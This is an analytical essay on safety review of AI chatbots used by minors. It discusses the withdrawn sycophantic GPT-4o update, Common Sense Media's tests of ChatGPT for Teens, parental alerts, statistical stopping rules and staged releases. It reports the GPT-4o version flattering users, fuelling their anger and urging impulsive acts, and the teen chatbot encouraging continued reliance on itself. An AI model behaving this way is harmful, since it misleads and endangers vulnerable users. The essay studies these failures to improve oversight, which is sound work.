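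In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model more "sycophantic," or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

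OpenAI's tests of the new version of GPT‑4o mostly looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI still finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

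Research rules would have required a review before the update but not before the Sunday-night fix, which was much like lowering a dangerous dose. The review may not have helped, though, because a reviewer who saw the same test results would probably have approved the update too. The best warning was a vague feeling among experienced testers that something was wrong, and OpenAI has since said it will block releases on such evidence even when the metrics are good.

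The case also shows a weakness in component analysis. A reviewer could have passed every part and still released a harmful combination, so someone also has to test the finished product.

OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. A rule that requires review only of important changes would have depended on judging the update's importance, which the company got wrong.

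### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones (THE Journal, *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*, 2025). This matters a lot for minors, because a child in distress is more likely to have a long conversation than a short one.

OpenAI reported progress soon afterwards, in October 2025. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The next month, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab used teen accounts to test four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT. Harrison Dupré reported in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

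Both results can be right. The long conversations in OpenAI's chart involved requests for instructions on self-harm or suicide. Refusing such a request is easier than noticing that a teen who never asks for anything dangerous is becoming ill.

A further update in May 2026 dealt with danger signs that build up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries," short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation. Safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across separate conversations.

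OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If "improved by 50%" means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, the earlier rate can't have been above about 67%, since one and a half times anything higher would exceed 100%. This doesn't contradict the 95% figure from October, because the tests were deliberately hard, but it shows how much the measured rate depends on which conversations a company tests.

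The summaries also complicate the case against memory. In the math app with the friend persona, remembering a child's personal life added risk and no benefit. But a note that she talked about suicide last Tuesday could save her life. Adam's Law seems to allow such notes, because in the text CalMatters publishes, the default setting against long-term memory doesn't cover information necessary to keep a child safe.

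### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

The best public evidence of how an update changes a product for minors is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. The Institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and August 2026, before OpenAI launched the teen version, then repeated the same tests on the new version between August 25 and September 28. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half of them before the launch.

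According to the Institute, ChatGPT for Teens is the ordinary chatbot with different settings, hidden prompts and message screening, plus some new features.

The mental health tests included 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how often each element appeared in ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent.

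| Element of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

ChatGPT for Teens therefore missed 26% of the referrals it should have made. This is a poor result, but the launch didn't cause most of it, because the earlier version had missed 23%. The three-point difference on 201 prompts could easily be chance, but the ten-point fall in hotlines is harder to attribute to chance.

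The most worrying change may be that ChatGPT nearly stopped asking questions after the launch. Before the launch, it often asked something like whether the teen was feeling faint right now. Clinicians ask such questions to learn how urgent the danger is.

The totals also hide large shifts in both directions. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. On suicide and self-harm prompts, it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering some kind of resource stayed at 88%.

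Other things improved or stayed the same. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play both before and after the change. The Institute's clinical reviewers thought much of what it said in a crisis was sound, and in some areas better than before. For instance, it refused to tell a 13-year-old the minimum number of calories she could live on, and it repeatedly urged her to tell her mother. Replies were about half as long, which should help a teen in distress, but their average reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth.

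OpenAI had promised that the teen version would not encourage emotional dependence, but its replies to 168 prompts about friendship and similar topics were mostly the same as before. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT's replies both before and after the change were that she didn't have to stop. In Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" on the points parents would care about.

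An update can also reduce a product's benefits. With the tutoring mode turned off, ChatGPT completed about 80% of the homework assignments that testers gave it before the launch and 100% (80 of 80) afterwards, though it usually suggested the tutoring mode first. If reviewers had approved the product because it helped children learn, they would need to reconsider that judgment as well as the risks.

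The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the teen settings caused these differences. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to fix the product, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to approve it, because a child uses the model and the settings together.

### The parental alerts

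To find out what triggers OpenAI's alerts to linked parents, the Institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and had testers play four teens in crisis for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, even when a tester playing a 14-year-old asked for a plan to end her life.

Four alerts arrived during the remaining weeks of testing. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. The two after the launch each came within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. All four concerned accounts that had already sent many messages about sensitive topics, so the Institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend more on an account's history than on how alarming a message was.

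If this is right, a teen who has used ChatGPT only for homework might get no alert the first time she mentions suicide. A safety feature could also behave differently for two children on the same day without any update, so a reviewer who tested only one kind of account would get a misleading result.

But the evidence for the role of history is fairly weak. There were only four alerts, and the accounts differed in other ways. The new ones were on the free plan, for example, while the Institute's published examples of alerts came from a paid account. A better test would use accounts that were identical except for their history.

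### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI rejected the findings. In *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, the company said that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Parent and teen accounts apparently have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The Institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and some for longer. None produced an alert, so the delay can explain only part of the result.

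The objection would be stronger if OpenAI had told parents about the delay. It updated its help page only after the Institute shared a draft of the assessment. A mother who links her account at 7 p.m. because she is worried about her son would reasonably expect the protections to work that evening.

OpenAI also disputes a test of its age prediction. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days discussing middle school and saying they were 13. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. In Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), the company says a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the system fails, but it did show that a child who states her age plainly can spend a week without the full protections.

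OpenAI told Fried that, in its own larger dataset, ChatGPT displayed crisis hotlines to under-18 users more often during the same period. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show how many referrals ChatGPT missed. Hotlines could appear more often because more teens were in crisis or because ChatGPT was offering them unnecessarily. In the Institute's tests, it offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though none of the prompts called for one. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing the share of conversations that needed a referral and didn't get one.

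### Tests that go out of date

The assessment appeared on October 7, seven weeks after the launch. The Institute had not been able to try the teen version at launch, as it explained in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Any child who used the product in those seven weeks did so before an independent assessment was available.

Assessments like this are slow because people do most of the work. Torney says in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that a full assessment can take weeks, and the product may have changed by the time the results come out. Automated testing is much faster, but it usually examines the model without the filters, memory and parental controls in the product a teen would use.

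The delay also gives companies a standard reply. When an earlier Common Sense Media report criticized Meta's chatbot, a Meta spokesperson said the tests came before important safety updates, according to Education Week (2025). That may well have been true, but any company that keeps updating its product could say the same after any critical report.

The solution is to test a version before releasing it to minors and then keep it fixed, as researchers do with a protocol. Adults could get updates as soon as they were ready, while minors stayed on the last version that passed. This looks feasible for major updates. OpenAI released five such updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, which leaves time for a three- or four-week assessment. Changes to instructions and filters probably come too often for a full assessment each time. Some are urgent safety fixes that minors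 should get at once, with a review afterwards.

### What should trigger a new review?

Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment for each "substantial modification," which it defines as a new version, release or other update that materially changes a companion chatbot's functionality or performance. After a chatbot's first audit, the company must also get an independent audit before releasing a substantial modification if the assessment shows an increased risk to children.

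Saving audits for the updates that look more dangerous makes sense, but the company itself judges whether a change is material and whether the risk has increased. A company that looks hard for new risks may have to pay for an audit and delay its release, while one that looks less carefully may avoid both. The GPT-4o update could have gone through without an audit even if everyone had acted honestly, since OpenAI's tests found nothing alarming.

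The FDA uses a different method for medical devices that contain AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that this could be especially useful for devices designed to evolve. Some changes still need a new application, and the guidance sets out when (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

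A plan for the math app might let its maker switch to a new model whenever that model solves at least 99% of 1,000 test problems, misses no more than 5% of crisis disclosures, and never claims to have feelings in 500 simulated goodbyes. Adding a voice or a memory for personal details would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

This seems better suited to AI than a rule about substantial modifications, because the company has to commit to its tests before it knows the results. A change of any size can go ahead if it passes the tests and is blocked if it fails. But somebody has to approve the plan, and Adam's Law has no body to do that.

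A plan can also miss changes that it has no test for. A plan written in 2024 might not have included a test for sycophancy, in which case the GPT-4o update could have passed. Plans for minors' products should therefore include a general condition, such as a full review whenever experienced testers think the product's behavior has changed in a way the tests don't measure.

Reviewers should also compare each update with the last version they approved, not the last one released. If every update made a chatbot miss 3% more referrals than the one before, no single update would seem material, but after ten updates it would miss about a third more.

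Neither trigger applies to changes caused by memory or drift, because no update takes place. Adam's Law partly makes up for this with its default settings. A one-hour limit on each session also restricts how far a conversation can drift. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the law mentions limits on long exchanges as one possible safeguard for any chatbot with memory.

### A worked stopping rule

Suppose reviewers decide that a chatbot for teens may miss at most 5% of needed referrals, in line with Common Sense Media's 95% minimum. Before releasing an update, the company runs 400 test conversations in which a teen needs outside help. The chatbot fails to suggest any in 30 of them, an observed miss rate of 7.5%.

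Another 400 conversations would give a slightly different rate, so the reviewers should look at the range of plausible rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.3% to 10.5%. Even its lower end is above the limit, so the release stops.

The rule has to cover less clear cases. With 400 conversations, 29 or more misses put the whole interval above 5%, and 11 or fewer put it all below. With 12 to 28 misses, the test can't show whether the chatbot is above or below the limit. In research on children, researchers have to show that a study is acceptable, so the equivalent rule would allow the update only if the chatbot had 11 or fewer misses.

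That rule is demanding, because a chatbot whose true rate was 4%, comfortably within the limit, would pass only about one time in eight. The company could improve its chances by testing many more conversations or by making the chatbot safer, and both would be good for children. But if the update fixed some other danger, blocking it by mistake would also do harm.

Companies should not be able to retry until they pass. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 5% has about a 2% chance of passing by luck. If the company could run 20 fresh sets of tests and submit the best one, the chance would be about 32%. Drug trials have the same problem with repeated checks, and the remedy is similar. The company should have to register each test in advance and report every result.

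The reviewers also have to decide what "stop" means for a product that children already use. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could go back to a version it considered safer. Under a 5% limit, that would not have solved the problem with ChatGPT for Teens, because the earlier version would have failed the test too. The Institute called on OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work. A less drastic option would be to keep the homework help and send mental health conversations to a simpler system that gives fixed advice and a hotline number.

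### What a missed-referral rate leaves out

A single rate gives every miss the same weight. If a chatbot fails in 20 of 400 conversations, its observed miss rate is 5% whether the 20 involve mild anxiety or a teen with a plan to kill herself. Reviewers could set a separate limit for each type of crisis, but each would need its own large set of tests. The Institute's results suggest that this would be worth the extra testing, because the overall rate barely changed while replies about depression almost stopped mentioning hotlines.

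A chatbot could also avoid missing any referrals by adding a hotline number to every message. Teens would soon stop reading the number, so a limit on missed referrals must be paired with a limit on unnecessary ones.

Experts don't always agree on which replies count as misses. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Reviewers can agree much more easily on whether a reply names a hotline than on whether the reply is good, but whether it names a hotline matters less. The Institute didn't measure how often its own reviewers agreed.

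A company that knows the test conversations can train its chatbot to handle those and little else, so reviewers should keep most of the conversations secret and replace them regularly. They should also vary the account's age and the conversation's length, since a chatbot that passes with a new account and a single message may fail with a three-month-old account after 150 messages.

Finally, a referral rate doesn't measure harms that don't look like a crisis. The flattering version of GPT-4o might have scored well on referrals while encouraging a teen to quit school or cut off her friends. Problems like this may become visible only after release, once many people use the product, which is how OpenAI found the flattery. A drug trial would have a monitoring committee to watch for them. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an independent group that sees complaints and usage data as they come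 in and can order the company to restore an earlier version. Adam's Law requires companies to let outsiders report incidents involving children, but the reports go to the company.

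## What does a per-child risk limit mean for millions of users?

The pediatric categories limit the risk to each child in a study, and the study's planned enrollment limits how many children bear that risk. If each of the 300 children in a study has a 1-in-100,000 yearly risk of severe harm, the expected number of cases is 0.003 a year, so the researchers will almost certainly see none. A chatbot that posed the same risk to 10 million young users would severely harm about 100 of them every year.

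The same per-child limit applies to the study and the chatbot. A reviewer could reasonably call both minimal risk, since a risk of 1 in 100,000 is lower than the estimated risk of death from a year of twice-daily car trips. But researchers have to ask their review board before enrolling 600 children instead of 300, while a company can double its users without anyone's permission.

Some proposed risk limits for adult research make sense only when few people are exposed. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026), which discusses studies that deliberately infect volunteers, cites David Resnik's proposal that no participant should face more than a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. At that limit, a study of 50 consenting adults would probably seriously harm nobody, but a product with 10 million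 users would seriously harm about 100,000 of them.

### What a trial without any cases can rule out

The 3/*n* rule of thumb for trials without any cases comes from the chance that *n* children go a year without a case. If the yearly risk of a harm is *p*, this chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Children followed for a year without a case | Upper bound on the yearly risk | Yearly cases among 10 million users at that risk |
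|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

Even if a trial of 300 children, a respectable size for the field, found no severe cases, the product could still cause almost 100,000 a year after release. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 child-years without a case. A company could reach that total faster by following 3.6 million children for a month, but it would miss any harm that takes longer to develop.

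The reassuring safety record of infection studies has the same limit. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 studies with more than 15,000 participants, which found 24 serious adverse events and no deaths or permanent damage. By the 3/*n* rule, the absence of deaths rules out an average risk of death above about 1 in 5,000. That bound is useful for planning another study of 50 people, but a product with 10 million users and a yearly risk of death just below it could kill almost 2,000 of them a year.

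The rule works only if researchers can tell which cases the product caused. Suppose 10 in 100,000 teens suffer a certain severe harm each year anyway, and a chatbot raises this to 11. A randomized trial would need about 16 million teens in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company could realistically run that trial, so evidence about harms like suicide will have to come from testing how the chatbot behaves and investigating individual cases.

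### How many crisis conversations are there?

A chatbot with a good detection rate can still miss many crises when it has millions of users. If it receives 10,000 clear disclosures of a crisis and just meets Common Sense Media's 95% minimum, it misses 500.

Actual products may do worse. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the teen version scored below 95% on three of the five severe harms the Institute treats as red lines. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study of conversations between young people and generative AI, in which the best moderation system missed about a third of the risky ones. At that rate, a chatbot would miss about 3,300 of 10,000 clear disclosures of a crisis, though the study counted other kinds of conversations as risky too.

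The latest company estimate appears to be from October 2025, when OpenAI said that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculated that this was 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same rate would now mean at least 1.5 million.

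Those figures cover users of all ages, and OpenAI gave no separate estimate for minors. In October 2026, the company released its first report on teen use. The report covers time spent, breaks and schoolwork, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. The story includes no figure for suicidal intent among teens.

Applying the 0.15% to minors is therefore a guess, and the real rate among teens could be much higher or lower. If 10 million minors used a chatbot in a given week and the rate held, 15,000 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal intent. If the chatbot missed 5% of them, that would be 750 minors that week. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate the number of teens affected in a year, because some would be in crisis for many weeks.

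Outsiders can't calculate how many of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's prevalence estimate received undesired responses. The company's October 2025 model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations for the test and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The failure rate in ordinary use could be far below 9%. OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses to such conversations had fallen by 65% in real use, but it didn't give the rate before or after.

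### Children whom a trial would have screened out

With a 5% miss rate among teens in crisis, the 750 missed teens are only 0.0075% of 10 million users, but a teen who has just told a chatbot that she wants to die has a 1-in-20 chance of being missed.

Trials can hide this problem by excluding the children most at risk. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's potential users have a history of serious depression and face a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of severe harm from it, while everyone else faces a risk of 1 in a million. A cautious trial would screen out the 2% and correctly find a very low risk among the rest. After release to 10 million children, the chatbot would severely harm about 210 a year, about 200 of them from the group the trial excluded.

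Infection studies can overstate the danger to their volunteers. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues explain that researchers usually estimate the risk of death from the death rate among infected people similar to the volunteers, which leaves out a study's own safeguards, such as stricter eligibility rules and close monitoring. A chatbot company that relies on a trial of healthy, supervised teens will probably make the opposite error and understate the risk to everyone else.

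Including a few vulnerable children in a general trial isn't enough. To rule out a risk above 1 in 1,000 in the depressed group, researchers would need to study about 3,000 depressed children and find no cases. An unselected trial would have to enroll 150,000 children to include that many. Recruiting them through clinics would be cheaper, and clinic staff could supervise them. But if the risk might be more than minimal, the researchers would need good reason to think the chatbot could help these children in particular.

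Average use can mislead in the same way. In its teen report, OpenAI said that average use was under 15 minutes a day and that less than 2% of teens used ChatGPT for more than three hours straight. But 2% of 10 million teens would be 200,000.

The report also found that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many conversations end within five minutes anyway, so without a comparison group this is only weak evidence that the reminders work. A company with millions of users could easily create such a group by delaying the reminder for a small random sample of them.

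### One fault can reach every child at once

Two products can pose the same risk to each child but have very different worst cases. Suppose one chatbot harms, on average, 1 in 100,000 users a year, each independently of the others. With 10 million users, it will usually harm between 80 and 120 a year. Another chatbot is harmless in most years but has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that severely harms 1 in 1,000 users before anyone fixes it. Each child's yearly risk is also 1 in 100,000, but with 10 million users, the fault would harm 10,000 children.

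An IRB seldom has to think about this difference, because a fault in one study can affect only that study's participants. A fault in a large chatbot can affect many children at once, because they share the same model, filters and settings. OpenAI automatically puts users it believes are minors in the teen version, so a mistake in that version could affect nearly all of them.

The same fault could realistically affect many users. OpenAI has said that when its systems fail to block content they should have blocked, it is usually because a classifier, the software that sorts messages by danger, rated the content as less severe than it was. If the classifier consistently underrates the severity of a certain way of talking about suicide, it will tend to do so for every teen who talks that way.

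Centralization also makes repairs faster. A company can correct a classifier for everyone in a day, whereas a toy maker might spend months recalling a million teddy bears. But the company can't fix a fault until somebody notices it, which is one reason to release a product to fewer children at first.

### Children who don't use the product

A girl who never uses a chatbot may still find that her friends have less time for her because they are talking to theirs. Her class might also change. In studies Saha and colleagues reviewed, some children asked AI questions they would otherwise have asked classmates, and some went quiet when others used AI answers to dismiss them. These studies suggest how such harm could happen, but not how common it would be if most children used chatbots.

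Effects like these may appear only when many children use a product. If one child in a class of 30 has a companion chatbot, the others can go on much as before, but if 25 have one, the remaining five may have fewer people to sit with at lunch.

An ordinary trial would probably understate the problem. Suppose children at a school spend 10 hours a week with friends before a companion chatbot is introduced. Afterwards, the children randomly assigned to use it spend seven hours with friends, and the rest spend eight because some of their friends are busy with the chatbot. Comparing the groups would show a loss of one hour, although users lost three and non-users lost two. Researchers could find the full effect by randomly choosing which schools get the chatbot and comparing them with the schools that don't.

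Subpart D doesn't help much here because it protects only the children in a study. Under the Common Rule, boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. Infection researchers do consider outsiders, for instance by quarantining volunteers so they don't infect anyone else, but no similar measure can stop a change in how teenagers spend their evenings from spreading.

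Non-users have already refused the product, so refusal can't protect them either. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe an approach in which the affected community decides whether a study's risk is acceptable and can reject the study even if some individuals would volunteer. A school could do something similar by consulting all its families, including those who don't want a chatbot, before giving one to every student. Consultation takes time and the loudest parents may dominate it, but asking only users for assent and their parents for permission would give the other children no say.

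### Should the total number of harmed children count?

If each of 10 million children faces a risk that her parents could reasonably accept, the 100 severe cases expected among them may not need further justification. A parent deciding whether to allow a product wants to know the risk to her own child, which doesn't depend on how many other children use it. It would also be odd to ban one chatbot with 10 million users but allow ten equally risky chatbots with a million users each. A fixed cap on each product's total harm would reward companies for splitting their products into separate brands, and it would eventually prohibit any product with some risk, such as a bicycle, once enough children used it.

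Benefits grow with scale too. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. The figure doesn't show how much teens benefit, and some of them may be using ChatGPT to do homework they should have done themselves. Still, if even a small share of this use helps, the total benefit across millions of teens could be large.

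Some benefits may be as serious as the harms. Suppose a chatbot persuades 1 in 20,000 users a year to get help for a dangerous problem they would otherwise have hidden. Among 10 million users, it would help 500 children and severely harm 100. The ratio would be the same with 300 users, so having more users can't by itself make a good product bad.

But the ratio of benefit to harm may not be the same for every child. If confident students get most of the benefit and depressed students suffer most of the harm, the total can be favorable even though the depressed students are worse off. Adding up small benefits is also questionable. With enough users, the pleasant evenings produced by a slightly more entertaining friend persona could outweigh any number of suicides. Most people would reject that conclusion, although they accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they drive their children to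 the movies.

The argument for counting the total is that the company can foresee the harm. A researcher with 300 participants has a 99.7% chance of harming none of them. A company with 10 million users can be almost certain that it will severely harm some children and can predict roughly how many. The parents didn't agree to that total, because each family considered only its own child. If the company releases the product anyway, it should be able to explain why about 100 severe injuries a year are worth accepting and why it can't prevent more of them.

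Total harm is more useful as a guide to how much a company should spend on safety than as a cap. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and halves a 1-in-100,000 risk. In a study of 300 children, it would cost about $670 million for each case prevented, and the researchers could reasonably skip it. In a product with 10 million young users, it would prevent 50 cases a year at $20,000 each, and leaving it out would be very hard to defend. The risk to each child is the same, but the company has a much stronger obligation than the researchers to reduce it.

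In discussing three-drug malaria treatment, Tindana and colleagues considered both the risk to each child and the total number of deaths. They had a good reason to treat nearly everyone, because the third drug might do little to slow resistance unless most patients took it. They even discussed withdrawing the two-drug treatment.

Most of a chatbot's benefits don't depend on how many other children use it. A girl can learn fractions from an AI tutor even if no one else in her town uses it. A company therefore has much less reason to reach every child at once.

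### Releasing a product in stages

With a staged release, a company offers the product to a small group, checks the results and expands only if they are good enough. This works best against faults that are common and cause harm quickly. If a fault severely harms 1 in 1,000 users within a week, releasing the product to 100,000 children first would limit the damage to about 100 cases, compared with about 10,000 if the company released it to 10 million at once.

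Staging protects children much less from rare harms that build up slowly. At a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, a two-week stage with 100,000 children would produce 0.04 cases on average, so the company would almost certainly see none and move on. Keeping 300,000 children at one stage for a year would be much more informative. The company would expect about three cases at that risk and about 30 if the risk were ten times as high.

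A gradual rollout isn't enough by itself to protect children. OpenAI's gradual rollout of ChatGPT for Teens was expected to take about two weeks, but the Institute's full assessment came out seven weeks after the launch. A company protects children better if it decides beforehand what it will measure at each stage and which results would stop the expansion.

Delaying a wider release also keeps children from benefiting. In the example where a chatbot helps 500 children a year and harms 100, limiting it to 300,000 users for a year would prevent 97 severe cases, but 485 children would miss out on help. Long stages therefore make more sense for products with doubtful benefits, such as companion chatbots, than for a tutor that has done well in several trials. They could do harm if they delayed an urgent safety fix.

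Children in the early stages bear extra risk for the sake of later users, so they should be volunteers who know the product is new and have their parents' permission. A company shouldn't choose a poor school district as its first stage just because the district will accept free software without asking many questions.

### Reporting incidents

Some harms are so rare that no stage before full release would reveal them, so companies also need to learn from individual cases. With 100,000 young users and an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, a company would see about one severe case a year and might dismiss it as a coincidence. If 20 such companies reported their cases to the same place, an investigator could compare about 20 a year and might notice that most began with the same kind of conversation.

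Harm from a chatbot is, in one respect, easier to investigate than harm from a drug. A doctor often can't tell whether a drug caused a patient's heart attack, but an investigator with permission to read a teen's conversations can see what the chatbot wrote before she hurt herself. Seeing those messages doesn't prove that she would have been safe without the chatbot.

Reports alone can't show how common a harm is. Forty reports among a million young users is ten times the rate of forty among 10 million, so companies would have to publish how many minors use their products. Many cases would also go unreported. In the Common Sense Media survey, only a third of the children who had seen something wrong from a chatbot had told a trusted adult.

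Automated monitoring could find more cases, but it produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. OpenAI compares it to testing for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 15,000 of 10 million weekly teen users are suicidal, and a system correctly classifies 99% of the teens who are suicidal and 99% of those who aren't. It would correctly flag 14,850 teens and wrongly flag about 100,000, so only about 13% of the flagged teens would be suicidal.

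Somebody then has to review more than 100,000 cases a week. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. If a company can't afford enough reviewers for 10 million minors, it has a good reason to serve fewer minors until it can.

### Testing older groups before younger ones

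Another kind of staging is by age, which has a precedent in biodefense. Many American soldiers had received the anthrax vaccine, but nobody had tested it on children, who would also need protection in an attack. A federal advisory board recommended a pediatric trial, provided it passed an ethical review, and the Secretary of HHS asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues for advice. The Commission responded in 2013 with *Safeguarding Children*.

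Healthy children would not benefit from the vaccine unless an attack occurred, so a trial before any attack offered no prospect of direct benefit. The children also had no disorder or condition that would allow a minor increase over minimal risk under section 46.406. The Commission concluded that the trial should normally pose no more than minimal risk. If that proved impossible, the trial could pose at most a minor increase over minimal risk and would need special federal review under section 46.407.

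Researchers needed to find out whether the risk was minimal without first exposing children to it. The Commission recommended "age de-escalation," which would start with the youngest adults. If the vaccine proved safe enough for them, researchers could reasonably infer that the risk to the oldest teenagers was also minimal and begin a trial with that group. Good results there would support a trial with slightly younger children, and so on. The Commission did not endorse an immediate trial in children because the earlier work had not yet been done.

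An AI company could follow similar steps with a new companion chatbot for teens:

1. Test it on 3,000 adults aged 18 and 19 for a year, measuring their loneliness, sleep and time with friends against a similar group without the chatbot.
2. If the results are good, repeat the trial with 16- and 17-year-olds, with their assent and their parents' permission.
3. Move on to 13- to 15-year-olds only if the older teens also do well.

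The company would stop if any group did badly. Each trial would be large enough to find common problems, but a year without a severe case among 3,000 users would rule out only risks above 1 in 1,000. Each age group would therefore need its own staged release after the trial.

The inference from one age group to the next is also weaker for chatbots than for vaccines. A 17-year-old's immune system is much like an 18-year-old's, but an 18-year-old who has just left home may use a companion chatbot quite differently from a 17-year-old who lives with her parents. Bad results among older teens would be a strong reason not to continue, but good results would be weaker evidence about younger teens, particularly if the age gap is wide.

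Age de-escalation also comes too late for chatbots that children already use. More than half of 9- to 12-year-olds in the Common Sense Media survey had used one. The method could still work for new features. A company that wanted to add a more emotional voice could offer it to adults first, then to 16- and 17-year-olds, while younger teens kept the old voice. The company would need reasonably accurate age assurance, or many younger teens would get the new voice in the first stage.

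AI toys are the hardest case, because adults don't normally use a talking bear made for 4-year-olds. Adult testers can check whether the bear says anything dangerous, but they can't find out by using it themselves whether a 4-year-old will believe that it misses her. The maker could start with 7-year-olds who still like stuffed animals, in short sessions with a parent in the room, and include younger children only if the older ones could put the bear down without getting upset.

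## Who would apply the categories, and would another safety regime do better?

Someone would have to decide whether a talking toy bear or a companion chatbot poses minimal risk, and companies would have good reason to seek a lenient reviewer. The decision could go to a committee inside the company, an independent board that the company pays, or a public agency, with a national panel for the hardest cases. Research oversight has used versions of all four.

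### Company committees and paid boards

A company committee would know the product best. It could read internal test results, question the engineers and review an urgent fix the same evening. But its members' salaries and shares would depend on the launch. University and hospital IRBs have a milder form of this conflict, because the institution gains money and prestige from the studies its own board reviews. Federal rules partly offset this by requiring an outside member and barring the institution's officials from approving a study the board has rejected. Such a veto would matter even more at an AI company. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering GPT-4o update even though some of its expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

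Drug companies often hire an independent board, usually a for-profit one, to review their studies. A board that rejects too many studies may lose clients. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported in 2023 that independent boards conducted 48% of reviews of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012.

In 2009, GAO tested such boards with a fake study of a surgical gel from a company that did not exist. One board approved it and two rejected it. Three boards are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a company needs only one approval. If each board had a one-in-three chance of passing an unsafe chatbot, a company that could try three would get an approval about 70% of the time. The FDA considered making sponsors disclose earlier reviews by other boards, but dropped the idea in 2006. For AI products, a regulator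 could assign boards at random, pay them from a common fund and publish every rejection.

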